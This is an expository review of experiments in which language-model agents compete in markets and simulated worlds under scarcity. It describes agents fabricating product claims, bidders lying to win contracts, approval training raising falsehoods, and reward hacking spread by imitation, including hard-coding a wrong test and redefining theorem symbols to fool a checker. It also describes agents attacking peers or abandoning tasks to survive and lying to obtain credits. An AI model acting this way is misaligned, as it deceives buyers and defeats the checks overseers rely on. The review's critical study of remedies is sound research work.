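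Gifts between agents can weaken the effect of any price. When Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise the group's total energy, the small models revived the large ones with donations. The large models lasted longer, but some small ones ran out of energy, and no agent earned as much as it spent.

Training a single model on both qualities has its own difficulties. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems with less writing. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase a reward. Correct answers received a basic reward plus a bonus for being short. In some runs, the length of wrong answers also affected the reward.

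The untrained model got 88.8 per cent of the test problems right with an average of 5,553 tokens per answer. After 400 training steps with a very small length term on wrong answers, it got 87.8 per cent right with 2,879 tokens. But by step 1,200 accuracy had fallen to 65.8 per cent and the average answer to 901 tokens. Two runs with larger length terms ended in much the same way. When only correct answers had a length term, one run finished at 84.4 per cent with 2,255 tokens, and another fell to 59.6 per cent with 591.

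Lee and colleagues blame the collapse on scoring each answer against others to the same question. If all the answers are wrong, their scores differ only by length, and training pushes the model to write less. But the reward formula they print for these runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which doesn't fit this explanation. One of the two runs with no length term for wrong answers also collapsed, so the cause is uncertain.

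The same thing could happen in a market that ranks agents by profit, whatever caused it here. If a question is so hard that every agent gets it wrong, they all pay the same fine, and the ranking for that round depends only on how many tokens each agent used. Lee and colleagues' remedy might also work in such a market. Their system reduces the bonus for brevity when accuracy drops, and it cut token use by 62 per cent on the test problems while keeping accuracy close to the original. A market operator could lower the token price whenever accuracy on a sample of checked answers starts to fall.

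Another approach is to score the two qualities separately, which avoids fixing an exchange rate between them in advance. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) evolved prompts this way, with one score for accuracy and one for cost. It discards a prompt from its final selection only if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Neither type in the hypothetical market would eliminate the other, because one is more accurate and the other is cheaper. The operator could choose between them at the end.

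In tests with three models and four tasks, this method did better than a standard two-score method in 8 of the 12 combinations. Its most accurate prompts were also competitive with those from methods that optimized only for accuracy. Unlike a market, it needs questions with known answers to grade every prompt, and no agent has to earn resources to survive.

Büssing and colleagues also count the cost of the tokens a model reads. For the models they tested, reading a token cost about a quarter as much as writing one. The arithmetic market charged only for the tokens a model wrote, so an agent's prompt could grow to any length at no cost to the agent.

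## Paying for work when the buyer can be deceived

A fine for wrong arithmetic works because anyone can check a multiplication. A customer who buys a legal summary, a used car or an advertising campaign often has to judge it by its appearance and the seller's claims. The agent's income then depends on the buyer's opinion of the work, and the agent may be able to raise that opinion without improving the work. In this case the buyer tries to judge the work and gets it wrong, whereas the token market paid for any answer, so the agents that gave useless answers there deceived nobody.

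### When deceiving the buyer pays

Suppose a job pays P. An honest agent spends c(honest) on doing it, and the buyer accepts the result with probability a(honest). A deceptive agent spends c(deceptive) on a poor substitute and on making it look good, and the buyer accepts that with probability a(deceptive). Deception is more profitable when

c(honest) − c(deceptive) > P × [a(honest) − a(deceptive)]

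The left side is what the agent saves by skipping the work. The right side is the income it loses because some buyers notice. If buyers can't tell the difference, the right side is zero, and the agent gains by skipping the work whenever doing so saves it anything.

The right side can also be negative, because an invented claim may sell better than the truth. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, showed four language models two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with made-up features. The least credulous model preferred the padded listing 80 per cent of the time when it had one false feature, and at least 90 per cent when it had several.

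Now let the operator inspect a share p of deliveries and charge a fine F for each deception it finds. If buyers can't tell the difference, deception pays only while

c(honest) − c(deceptive) > pF

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, give a worked case. A good product sells for $8 and costs $4 to make, while a poor one costs $2. An honest seller of good products earns $4 a sale, and one who passes off poor products as good earns $6. With a fine of $8, the deceiver's average profit is 6 − 8p, which is less than $4 once the operator catches more than a quarter of deceptive sales. Rarer inspections need larger fines:

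| Share of deliveries inspected | Honesty pays if the fine is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4 |
| 25% | $8 |
| 10% | $20 |
| 5% | $40 |
| 1% | $200 |

Large, rare fines work less well when agents can go bankrupt. An agent with $20 can't pay a $40 fine in full, so it loses only the $20 and whatever it would have earned later. Rare inspections also let deceivers build up money before they are caught. If 5 per cent of sales are inspected, a deceiver makes 19 sales on average before its first fine and earns $114 from them, while an honest seller earns $76 from the same number. If the richest agents are copied, the deception may have spread before that first fine. A designer could reduce this risk by inspecting an agent's past work before copying the agent.

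If inspectors sometimes fine honest sellers by mistake, the fine must be larger to deter deception. For example, if they catch 30 per cent of deceptive sales but wrongly fine 10 per cent of honest ones, the fine has to exceed $10 instead of about $7, and honest sellers lose an average of at least $1 a sale to wrongful fines.

Sellers stop gaining from deception when buyers learn to correct for it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes a test in which eight models advised a receiver whose interests differed from theirs. In theory, the adviser should send a deliberately vague message here. But the receiver had already adjusted to how each model slanted its advice, and switching to the vague message left the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 cases. Buyers can learn to make this kind of correction only if they eventually find out what was true.

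### Agents that rewrite their own pitch

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that compete for contracts. Each of their 50 scenarios has a client with a request and two bidders, whose private profiles list their real skills, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A separate copy of GPT-4o audits the bidders by comparing each statement with the bidder's profile. Its judgements agreed well with those of human reviewers.

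In one scenario, the client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can build it in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can truthfully offer what the client wants, and the client is instructed to check whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements.

After a session of five rounds, a bidder learns the outcome, considers why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues let each agent do this once. They removed no agents and copied none, so any change came from a single act of self-revision, although they describe the result as an evolutionarily stable strategy. These are the averages for six models when the instructions didn't mention deception:

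| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| Deceptive claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns containing a falsehood | 48% | 63% |

The agents were already lying in most sessions before they revised anything, so the experiment shows deception becoming more frequent, not honest agents turning dishonest. The jump in contracts won is hard to interpret because the starting figures match those from a format in which each bidder sends one message. In that format, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 12 per cent, even though the client is supposed to name a winner every time.

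In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues steered the revision. They advised some agents to compete honestly, encouraged others to deceive, and gave the rest no guidance. All the agents were allowed to misrepresent themselves. Among those advised to compete honestly, the share of turns containing a falsehood fell to about 40 per cent, but Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that honesty requires more elaborate rhetoric. But their measure counts falsehoods, so a simpler explanation is that these agents told more lies in fewer turns.

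Gemini still won every contract when guided towards honesty, but deceptive strategies transferred better. When agents took a strategy from one scenario into nine new ones, the deception-guided versions of Gemini and Qwen won every time, while the honesty-guided Qwen won 67 per cent of the time. This makes sense, because a bidder willing to lie can fit its promises to any client without being limited by what it can do.

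The advice to be honest included a warning that being caught would ruin an agent's reputation, but the arena had no reputations or fines, so p in the inequality was zero. The researchers tried no other remedy.

### Training on an audience's approval

The same pressure can work through training, where approval changes a model's weights. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each read two messages and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to produce the message most of them preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Approval selected among messages, and no agent had to earn its survival.

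The results for the version with comments are below. The gain in approval is how many percentage points above 50 the trained model scored against the same model before training. GPT-4o judged whether the messages contained false or misleading content.

| Task and model | Gain in approval | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
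| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods were often small. A pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone, and a post about a bombing changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

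El and Zou's best-known figures are relative increases, which look more dramatic than the absolute changes. The 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, from training Llama without the comments, with a 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation, from training it with them. In the run without the comments, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent.

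The result also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar details instead of biographies, the models again gained approval. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent on average and populist rhetoric in elections by 19 per cent, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Approval training therefore increased falsehood often enough to be a concern, though it doesn't reliably increase every kind. The gain in approval carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

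El and Zou tested no remedy, but they found that OpenAI's training service refused their election material. They note that the service had no comparable block for sales or social media.

A more sceptical audience may not help if it can't check the facts, because its scepticism raises the reward for stronger lies. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models received a reward only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the average shift achieved by Qwen3-8B rose from 0.37 to 0.86. After 100 training steps, models trained on a neutral listener used false information at a rate of 0.73, while those trained on the stubborn listener did so almost every time.

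### Dishonest sellers and price wars

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), language models act as both buyers and sellers. Its used-car market has twelve sellers and twelve buyers, who trade for 50 rounds. One dishonest operator controls several of the sellers and advertises poor cars as good ones, writing each listing in a different style. Buyers rate sellers after a purchase. When a dishonest seller's rating falls below 0.3, the operator replaces that identity with a new one rated 0.8.

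Dishonest identities took less than 5 per cent of revenue when they made up three of the twelve sellers. When they made up nine, they took 10 to 17 per cent, depending on which model played the buyers. Honest sellers suffered too, because buyers grew wary and bids fell from about ten a round to six. Honest sellers had ratings near the maximum and dishonest ones had ratings around 0.4 to 0.5, but the buyers made poor use of this difference.

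Replacing bankrupt agents with copies can create the same problem as letting a dishonest seller open a new account. If a copy inherits its parent's tricks but starts with a clean record, bankruptcy lets the dishonest lineage escape its bad ratings. Attaching ratings to the lineage would prevent this, but it would also punish descendants that have changed.

Karten and colleagues first prompted buyers to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality and to weigh the seller's rating. With six dishonest identities in the market, this cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30 per cent and brought buyers from heavy losses to near break-even. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which raised its detection of dishonest sellers from 88 to 92 per cent even as the number of dishonest identities grew. But the trained model bought from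 honest sellers only 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so it was safer partly because it bought little.

Their other market has no deception, but it can still remove honest agents. Five firms sell an identical product for a simulated year, and each customer buys from the cheapest firm they can see. Firms that run out of cash leave for good. When customers compared three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 per cent of those run by GPT 5.4. Firms cut prices below cost, and the survivor then charged more than three times the cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt.

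Price wars make the buyer's problem worse. In the example where a good product costs $4 to make and a bad one costs $2, suppose competition drives the price of a good product down to $3. An honest seller loses $1 on each sale, while a seller who passes off a bad product as good still makes $1. As in the arithmetic market, a fine can't fix this, because the price still doesn't cover the cost of honest work.

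Prompting some firms to keep their prices above cost helped when customers saw only one firm at a time. Bankruptcy rates were between 13 and 20 per cent when three of the five firms had the prompt. When customers compared all five, more than 65 per cent of firms failed even if every one had the prompt. Training worked better, though the episodes lasted only 32 days. The trained firms' survival rate rose from 21 to 87 per cent. Their untrained competitors, which had all failed before, survived 68 per cent of the time because the trained firms no longer undercut them. Neither market copied successful agents, so the failures came from how existing models behaved and the improvements came from prompting and training.

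### Cheating that spreads without removing anyone

A trick can also take over a population by imitation, even when no agent's weights change and none goes bankrupt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agent sessions. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong visible test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

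When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced most of that difference to one sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

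Part of this effect comes from approval and part from instruction, since the file also shows agents a method that works. Changing only the label separates the two causes. The figures below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
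| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents still copied the rejected cheats because the code stayed in the file. Warnings worked well if they came before the system accepted the cheat. In one test with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

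Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate test, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty file. The gap narrowed to 39 against 32 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

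Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. No honest program could pass every test in these tasks, so the results show how agents behave when the payment rule is broken, not how often they cheat on fair work.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports a similar case in a working research system. One agent in a group proving theorems found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the statement became trivially true. The checker accepted the proof because it compared only the text. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

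Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that cheating passed between coding agents and also led the system to assign more tasks to the cheaters. Where agents can go bankrupt, the income from those extra tasks would help cheaters survive, so imitation and selection could reinforce each other. An operator who removed a cheater would also have to remove its method from any shared library. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

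### Making deception cost more

Asking sellers to be honest does little under competition. In the market that Yang and colleagues built, sellers told to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent. Two experiments tested whether penalties work better.

Lei and colleagues ran ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o, for ten rounds. In one version, buyers could only leave ratings. In the other, sellers could also stake money on a claim, and a buyer who found it false could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the $8 stake. With staking, deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13 to 3 per cent of all sales. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and the benefit to buyers nearly doubled.

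In the version with ratings alone, buyers bought everything on offer, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales and deception was always the most profitable choice. The sellers still deceived in only about one sale in eight. That restraint came from the model, since the market gave sellers no reason for it. The experiment didn't remove or copy sellers, but selecting them by profit would favour the variants with the least restraint.

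Sellers can choose not to offer a stake, so stakes work only if buyers avoid claims without one. Stakes also did little when the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war. There were 8.0 deceptive sales per run with stakes and 9.8 with ratings alone. Actual prices stayed fixed, so the sellers were reacting to the messages.

Yang and colleagues dealt with the harder case in which the platform never learns the truth and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Their rule lowers a seller's reputation by

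penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is an allowance set slightly above the usual rate of mistaken complaints, and r is the seller's current reputation. The constant c sets the overall severity. The λ term makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because buyers check them less and so report fewer of their lies. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 to 96 per cent under the penalties without an allowance.

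The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers lied, apparently because they didn't connect lost sales with their false claims. Yang and colleagues then added a short note, shown after a seller's reputation fell, suggesting that it reconsider whatever might have caused the drop. When sellers remembered that lesson, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. The existing agents changed their behavior without any selection.

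Bankruptcy and copying might make the note unnecessary. The penalty already reduced dishonest sellers' sales, and a seller that loses enough sales goes broke whether or not it understands why. This would work only if upkeep were high enough for the lost sales to bankrupt a seller, and if replacements didn't start with a clean reputation.

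## Deciding how scarce to make the resource and how fast to replace agents

An upkeep charge high enough to bankrupt a dishonest seller can also bankrupt an honest one after a run of bad luck. The operator has to decide how scarce to make the resource and how soon to replace an agent whose balance is low. Waiting leaves weak agents at work for longer, but acting quickly means judging agents on only a few results, some of which are due to luck.

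### A market that removes its poorest agent

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested two speeds of replacement in a labour market where 25 agents hired one another for tasks such as editing documents and querying data. Each of five small or inexpensive models ran five agents, one in each of the same five specialities.

In each round, an agent receives tasks from its owner but can't do them itself. It posts them, and other agents send sealed bids with a price and a plan. The winner does the work at its own expense. The agent that posted the task inspects the result, pays between half and all of the agreed price, and collects the task's reward from its owner. Every six rounds, the system removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. Liu and colleagues ran each condition ten times for 24 rounds.

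This market produced 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task as a version in which the same agents did their own tasks. Surplus here is the quality-adjusted value of the work minus the cost of computing. Selection can hardly explain the gain, because a 24-round run replaces at most four of the 25 agents. A more likely reason is that trade sends tasks to agents with the right speciality.

Buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures but judged anything in between poorly. For work that scored above 0 but below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Even when work scored at least 0.5, sellers received less than 95 per cent of the agreed price in 14 per cent of cases. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce these errors. An agent's wealth was therefore a noisy measure of the quality of its work.

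In another condition, the system removed three agents every three rounds, six times the standard rate. Both work quality and the agents' wealth fell. Liu and colleagues call the drop severe, but they report it only as a standardised effect, so it's hard to tell how much worse off a customer would have been.

Each copy received its parent's model and speciality without mutation, so agents could not evolve bad habits. Selection could only change the mix of the 25 existing types. Even the fast condition removed at most 24 agents per run, roughly one complete replacement of the population.

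### Why fast replacement can remove the wrong agents

Quality may have fallen because three rounds are too few to tell good agents from bad ones. Suppose one agent gets 80 per cent of tasks right and another gets 60 per cent. The operator gives both the same number of tasks, removes the one with the lower score and tosses a coin if they tie.

| Tasks completed by each agent | Weaker agent ties or wins | Operator removes the better agent |
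|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 30% |
| 10 | 22% | 16% |
| 30 | 6% | 4% |

An operator who decides after three tasks removes the better agent almost a third of the time. Waiting for ten tasks roughly halves that risk. An operator who can't wait could remove only agents that fail all three tasks. The weaker agent is eight times as likely as the better one to fail all three, but it does so only 6 per cent of the time, so most weak agents would stay.

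Diagon's pricing adds another source of luck. The reward for a contract is

reward = 10 × 5 × c ÷ s

where c is what a reference model spends on one unit of the work and s is the task's success rate. Each contract covers ten units, and five is a fixed markup. If the reference model spends 2 cents a unit, the contract is worth $1 when the task always succeeds and $2 when it succeeds half the time. An agent can therefore get rich early because its owner happened to give it valuable tasks.

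Fast replacement may also do harm even when it picks the right agents. The population starts with only one agent of each type, so removing an agent before it has been copied permanently eliminates its type. The agents also came to trade repeatedly with partners they chose using payment histories, and replacing a partner ends that relationship. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations from luck.

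Fast replacement alone is unlikely to be the problem. The accuracy market for arithmetic answers replaced about 18 of its 20 agents over 25 rounds, a similar proportion to Diagon's fast condition, and its accuracy rose. All its agents faced the same questions, so their balances closely tracked their skill. Its rewriting step also kept supplying new prompts, whereas Diagon could only copy what it already had.

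### When chance outweighs selection

In a small population, a better variant can also disappear by chance before it spreads. Population geneticists use a rule of thumb based on N × s, where N is the number of agents and s is a variant's selective advantage. An agent with s = 0.05 tends to leave 5 per cent more copies than its rivals. If N × s is well below 1, drift (random variation in which agents leave copies) mostly determines what spreads, and if it is well above 1, selection has a strong influence. With 20 agents, an advantage of less than about 5 per cent is therefore hard to distinguish from luck, while with 1,000 agents the threshold is about 0.1 per cent.

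The Moran model, a standard model in population genetics, gives exact figures for a simple case. One randomly chosen agent leaves at a time and a copy of another takes its place, with fitter agents more likely to be copied. If a single new agent has relative fitness r = 1 + s, its descendants eventually take over the population with probability

(1 − 1/r) ÷ (1 − 1/rᴺ)

| Selective advantage | Chance of takeover, 25 agents | Chance of takeover, 250 agents |
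|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| 4% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

An agent with a 1 per cent advantage is barely more likely to take over a population of 25 than an agent with no advantage, but nearly three times as likely to take over a population of 250. An agent with a 10 per cent advantage still fails to take over about nine times out of ten in either population. A larger population helps mainly because it produces more good variants, and because neutral or slightly harmful ones are less likely to take over by chance.

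The N in this rule is the effective population size, which can be much smaller than the number of agents. If only a few agents become parents, the population changes by chance as fast as a smaller one would. Diagon copies only its richest agent, so one lucky agent can supply the next replacement. Even the neutral run of the arithmetic market lost about two-thirds of its founding lineages. If one lineage takes over in a single run, that is therefore weak evidence that it was better.

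### Upkeep as a filter

Diagon removes agents on a schedule. Where agents leave only through bankruptcy, the level of scarcity also sets the speed of replacement.

Suppose each agent does one task a round and earns 10 units if it succeeds. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time earns 8 units a round on average, and one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time earns 6. If upkeep is 5 units a round, both make a profit and can stay indefinitely. If it is 9, both eventually go bankrupt. Only an upkeep between 6 and 8 removes the weaker agent and lets the better one build up a balance.

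At an upkeep of 7, the better agent gains 1 unit a round on average and the weaker one loses 1. If the upkeep stays fixed, a larger opening balance makes the better agent less likely to go bankrupt through bad luck, but it also keeps the weaker one alive longer. With 20 units, the better agent has a 6 to 11 per cent chance of going bankrupt at some point, and the weaker one lasts about 24 rounds on average. With 50 units, the better agent's risk falls below half a per cent, but the weaker one lasts about 54 rounds on average.

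This calculation assumes that agents don't change how they work as their balances fall. Language models may change, and most experiments that put them under this kind of pressure provide more evidence about their reactions than about selection.

### What existing models do when energy runs short

In Sugarscape, a simulation Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, simple agents gather food on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models in a similar world. An agent used 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay still, and gained 50 when it found food. It could share energy with a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. The researchers gave the agents no goal, but told them that an agent without energy would die and that killing another agent was a way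 to get more energy.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half, and the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83 per cent of trials.

These percentages rest on very few trials. The reported averages and spreads fit six trials per model, which would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six. Adding one sentence that told agents they were players in a simulation game reduced this to one in six. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacking.

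In a second test, agents had to travel north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In one version, the route crossed poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every trial without the poison but in only a third of trials with it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Some of the refusals may have been sensible, since an agent that dies on the way can't bring anything back. Even so, an operator who threatens agents with removal risks making them abandon their work.

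Selection within the experiment produced none of this behaviour. The agents in the two-agent trials had far too little energy to reproduce. Agents did have offspring in longer runs, with up to 60 agents and 1,000 steps, but parent and child ran the same model with the same instructions, so selection had no inherited difference in aggression to act on. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to pretraining on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

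### Two weeks in a simulated town

Longer experiments can look more like evolution because behaviour has more time to change. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of a simulated town, each run for 15 days with ten agents. The town has more than 40 locations, and agents have over 120 tools and can vote on new rules. They must act to earn energy, and they die if it runs out or if the others vote to remove them. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software allowed them.

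The company behind the simulation published its own account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, which gives these crime counts:

| Model running the agents | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

The paper counts only 237 crimes in the mixed town, and neither account explains the difference. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't do what was necessary to earn energy.

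Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the record of their credits. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged others for credits, claiming to have none and to be about to shut down, when it still had some. That was more than in any other town. The comparable figure for Gemini was three, although the method can miss cases. Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime, so a population that looks honest can still contain agents that live partly on credits they get by lying.

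Agents also behaved differently depending on their neighbours. Grok's rate of crimes per action fell from 4.6 per cent in a town of only Grok agents to 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes when living only with each other, and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Emergence AI presents this as safe agents learning unsafe habits from their peers, but three crimes are weak evidence for that.

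No town gained a new agent, so there was no inheritance and no selection in the evolutionary sense. Agents in the mixed town approved a proposal to create one, but it never appeared. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' explanation that the models committed crimes because they had ample time to evolve distinct personalities. The Grok agents needed only four days, which suggests that much of the behaviour came from the models as they were. Even if the operators had replaced dead agents with copies of survivors, survival alone would not have favoured the peaceful Claude agents over the Gemini agents, since all ten agents survived in each of those two towns.

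The AI governance newsletter aigovernancelead raised further objections in *Emergence World* shortly after the release. It pointed out that the makers had designed the tools and incentives, that each town had only ten agents, that chance affected the results, and that nobody had independently audited them. The makers concede part of this. They say overall outcomes were consistent across several runs of each configuration, but the published figures come from one representative run of each. They also chose inexpensive models and make no causal claims about them.

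### A population that inherits its personality

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world in which agents do inherit something. Each population starts with 20 agents on a grid, all running the same DeepSeek model. Each agent has 50 units of energy, loses one per step and dies after at most 100 steps, even if well fed. It can leave written notes for others, give energy away or take it from a neighbour.

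An agent's prompt lists its scores for eight personality traits, including honesty, agreeableness, dominance and desire to reproduce. An agent that spends enough energy can create offspring with the same scores, except that each score has a 50 per cent chance of changing by a small random amount. Agents that find enough food and decide to reproduce leave descendants, without an operator ranking them or choosing parents.

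Under the standard conditions, with scarce food, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. Since no agent could live longer than 100 steps, that covers at least 16 successive lifetimes. When traits that affect reproduction are heritable, this is long enough for selection to change the population. For example, a stronger desire to reproduce should spread as long as it doesn't leave parents or offspring too short of energy.

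But the main results track the agents' notes and social behaviour rather than changes in their inherited traits, and there was no neutral run for comparison. So although selection probably occurred, the study doesn't show what it favoured. Selection also can't explain the first thefts. In one run, an agent was already taking energy from a neighbour by the third step, and the neighbour took some back in self-defence. That behaviour came from the pretrained model and the agents' starting traits.

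Hostility was rare, and agents gave energy away more often than they behaved aggressively. They stole far more often when they could write notes but not read them. Another language model labelled most of the behaviour, so these counts depend on the accuracy of its labels. The researchers suggest that shared notes helped agents coordinate and so rely less on taking energy from one another. If that explanation is right, an operator might be able to reduce theft without changing the food supply.

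### The search for a middle range

In 1908, the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson reported that mice formed a habit best when the stimulus was moderate. Pasichnyk looked for a similar pattern in language models in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026). Sixteen agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food on a small grid, where they could also trade, attack one another or train their abilities. Each agent lost a fixed amount of food per turn as upkeep, and the food supply was the same in every run.

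| Upkeep | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions | Attacks | Attacks per 100 actions | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1.7 | 76 | 11.7 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.2 | 63 | 11.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 6.9 | 61 | 14.6 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 5.2 | 39 | 12.7 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 4.0 | 19 | 9.5 | 1 |

Trade peaked at an upkeep of 5, even after adjusting for the fact that agents under heavier pressure died sooner and took fewer actions. At 7, agents attempted the most trades per action, but fewer than half succeeded. Total attacks fell as upkeep rose, mostly because fewer agents were left to fight, but attacks per action, like trade, were highest at 5.

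The evidence for this curve is weak because each level had a single run, apart from one repeat at an upkeep of 2, which gave 12 trades and 85 attacks. Earlier runs with a previous version of the simulator, at the same upkeep and with the same number of food sources, produced 37, 4 and 0 trades. That range is wider than the difference between the peak and the ends of the curve. Even at the gentlest level, 12 or 13 of the 16 agents died.

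Pasichnyk also tried competition for mates as a milder form of pressure. Half the agents could propose to produce offspring, and the other half could accept or refuse. In the only run, no agents attacked, and 12 of the 19 agents, counting offspring, survived. But this version also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and a new action for sending messages, so the change in behaviour may have had other causes. Offspring inherited a blend of their parents' abilities with some random variation, but only three were born, far too few for selection to have shaped the population. The survival runs had no reproduction, so the trade and violence in them came from how the existing model reacted.

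TerraLingua offers a better comparison of abundant and scarce food. When agents saw a longer history of past events, populations with abundant food lasted 419 steps on average, while those with scarce food lasted 755. Matching the length of history matters because longer histories seemed to make populations less stable. Communities with abundant food also showed more aggression and more fights over territory. These results only hint that abundance can be harmful, because each condition had five runs and the abundant food was also spread more evenly.

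Other experiments also suggest that extremes are bad, but they measure different things. In Avida, a moderate inflow to the resource pools produced the most species, and in Economy of Minds, the average mathematics score fell when upkeep rose tenfold or rewards changed in either direction. Diagon compared only two speeds of replacement and found the faster one worse, so we can't tell whether the slower one was close to the best. None of these studies measured skill at a useful task across many levels of scarcity, with repeated runs and heritable variation. There is reasonable evidence that too much pressure does damage, but none that a single level would be best for different populations.

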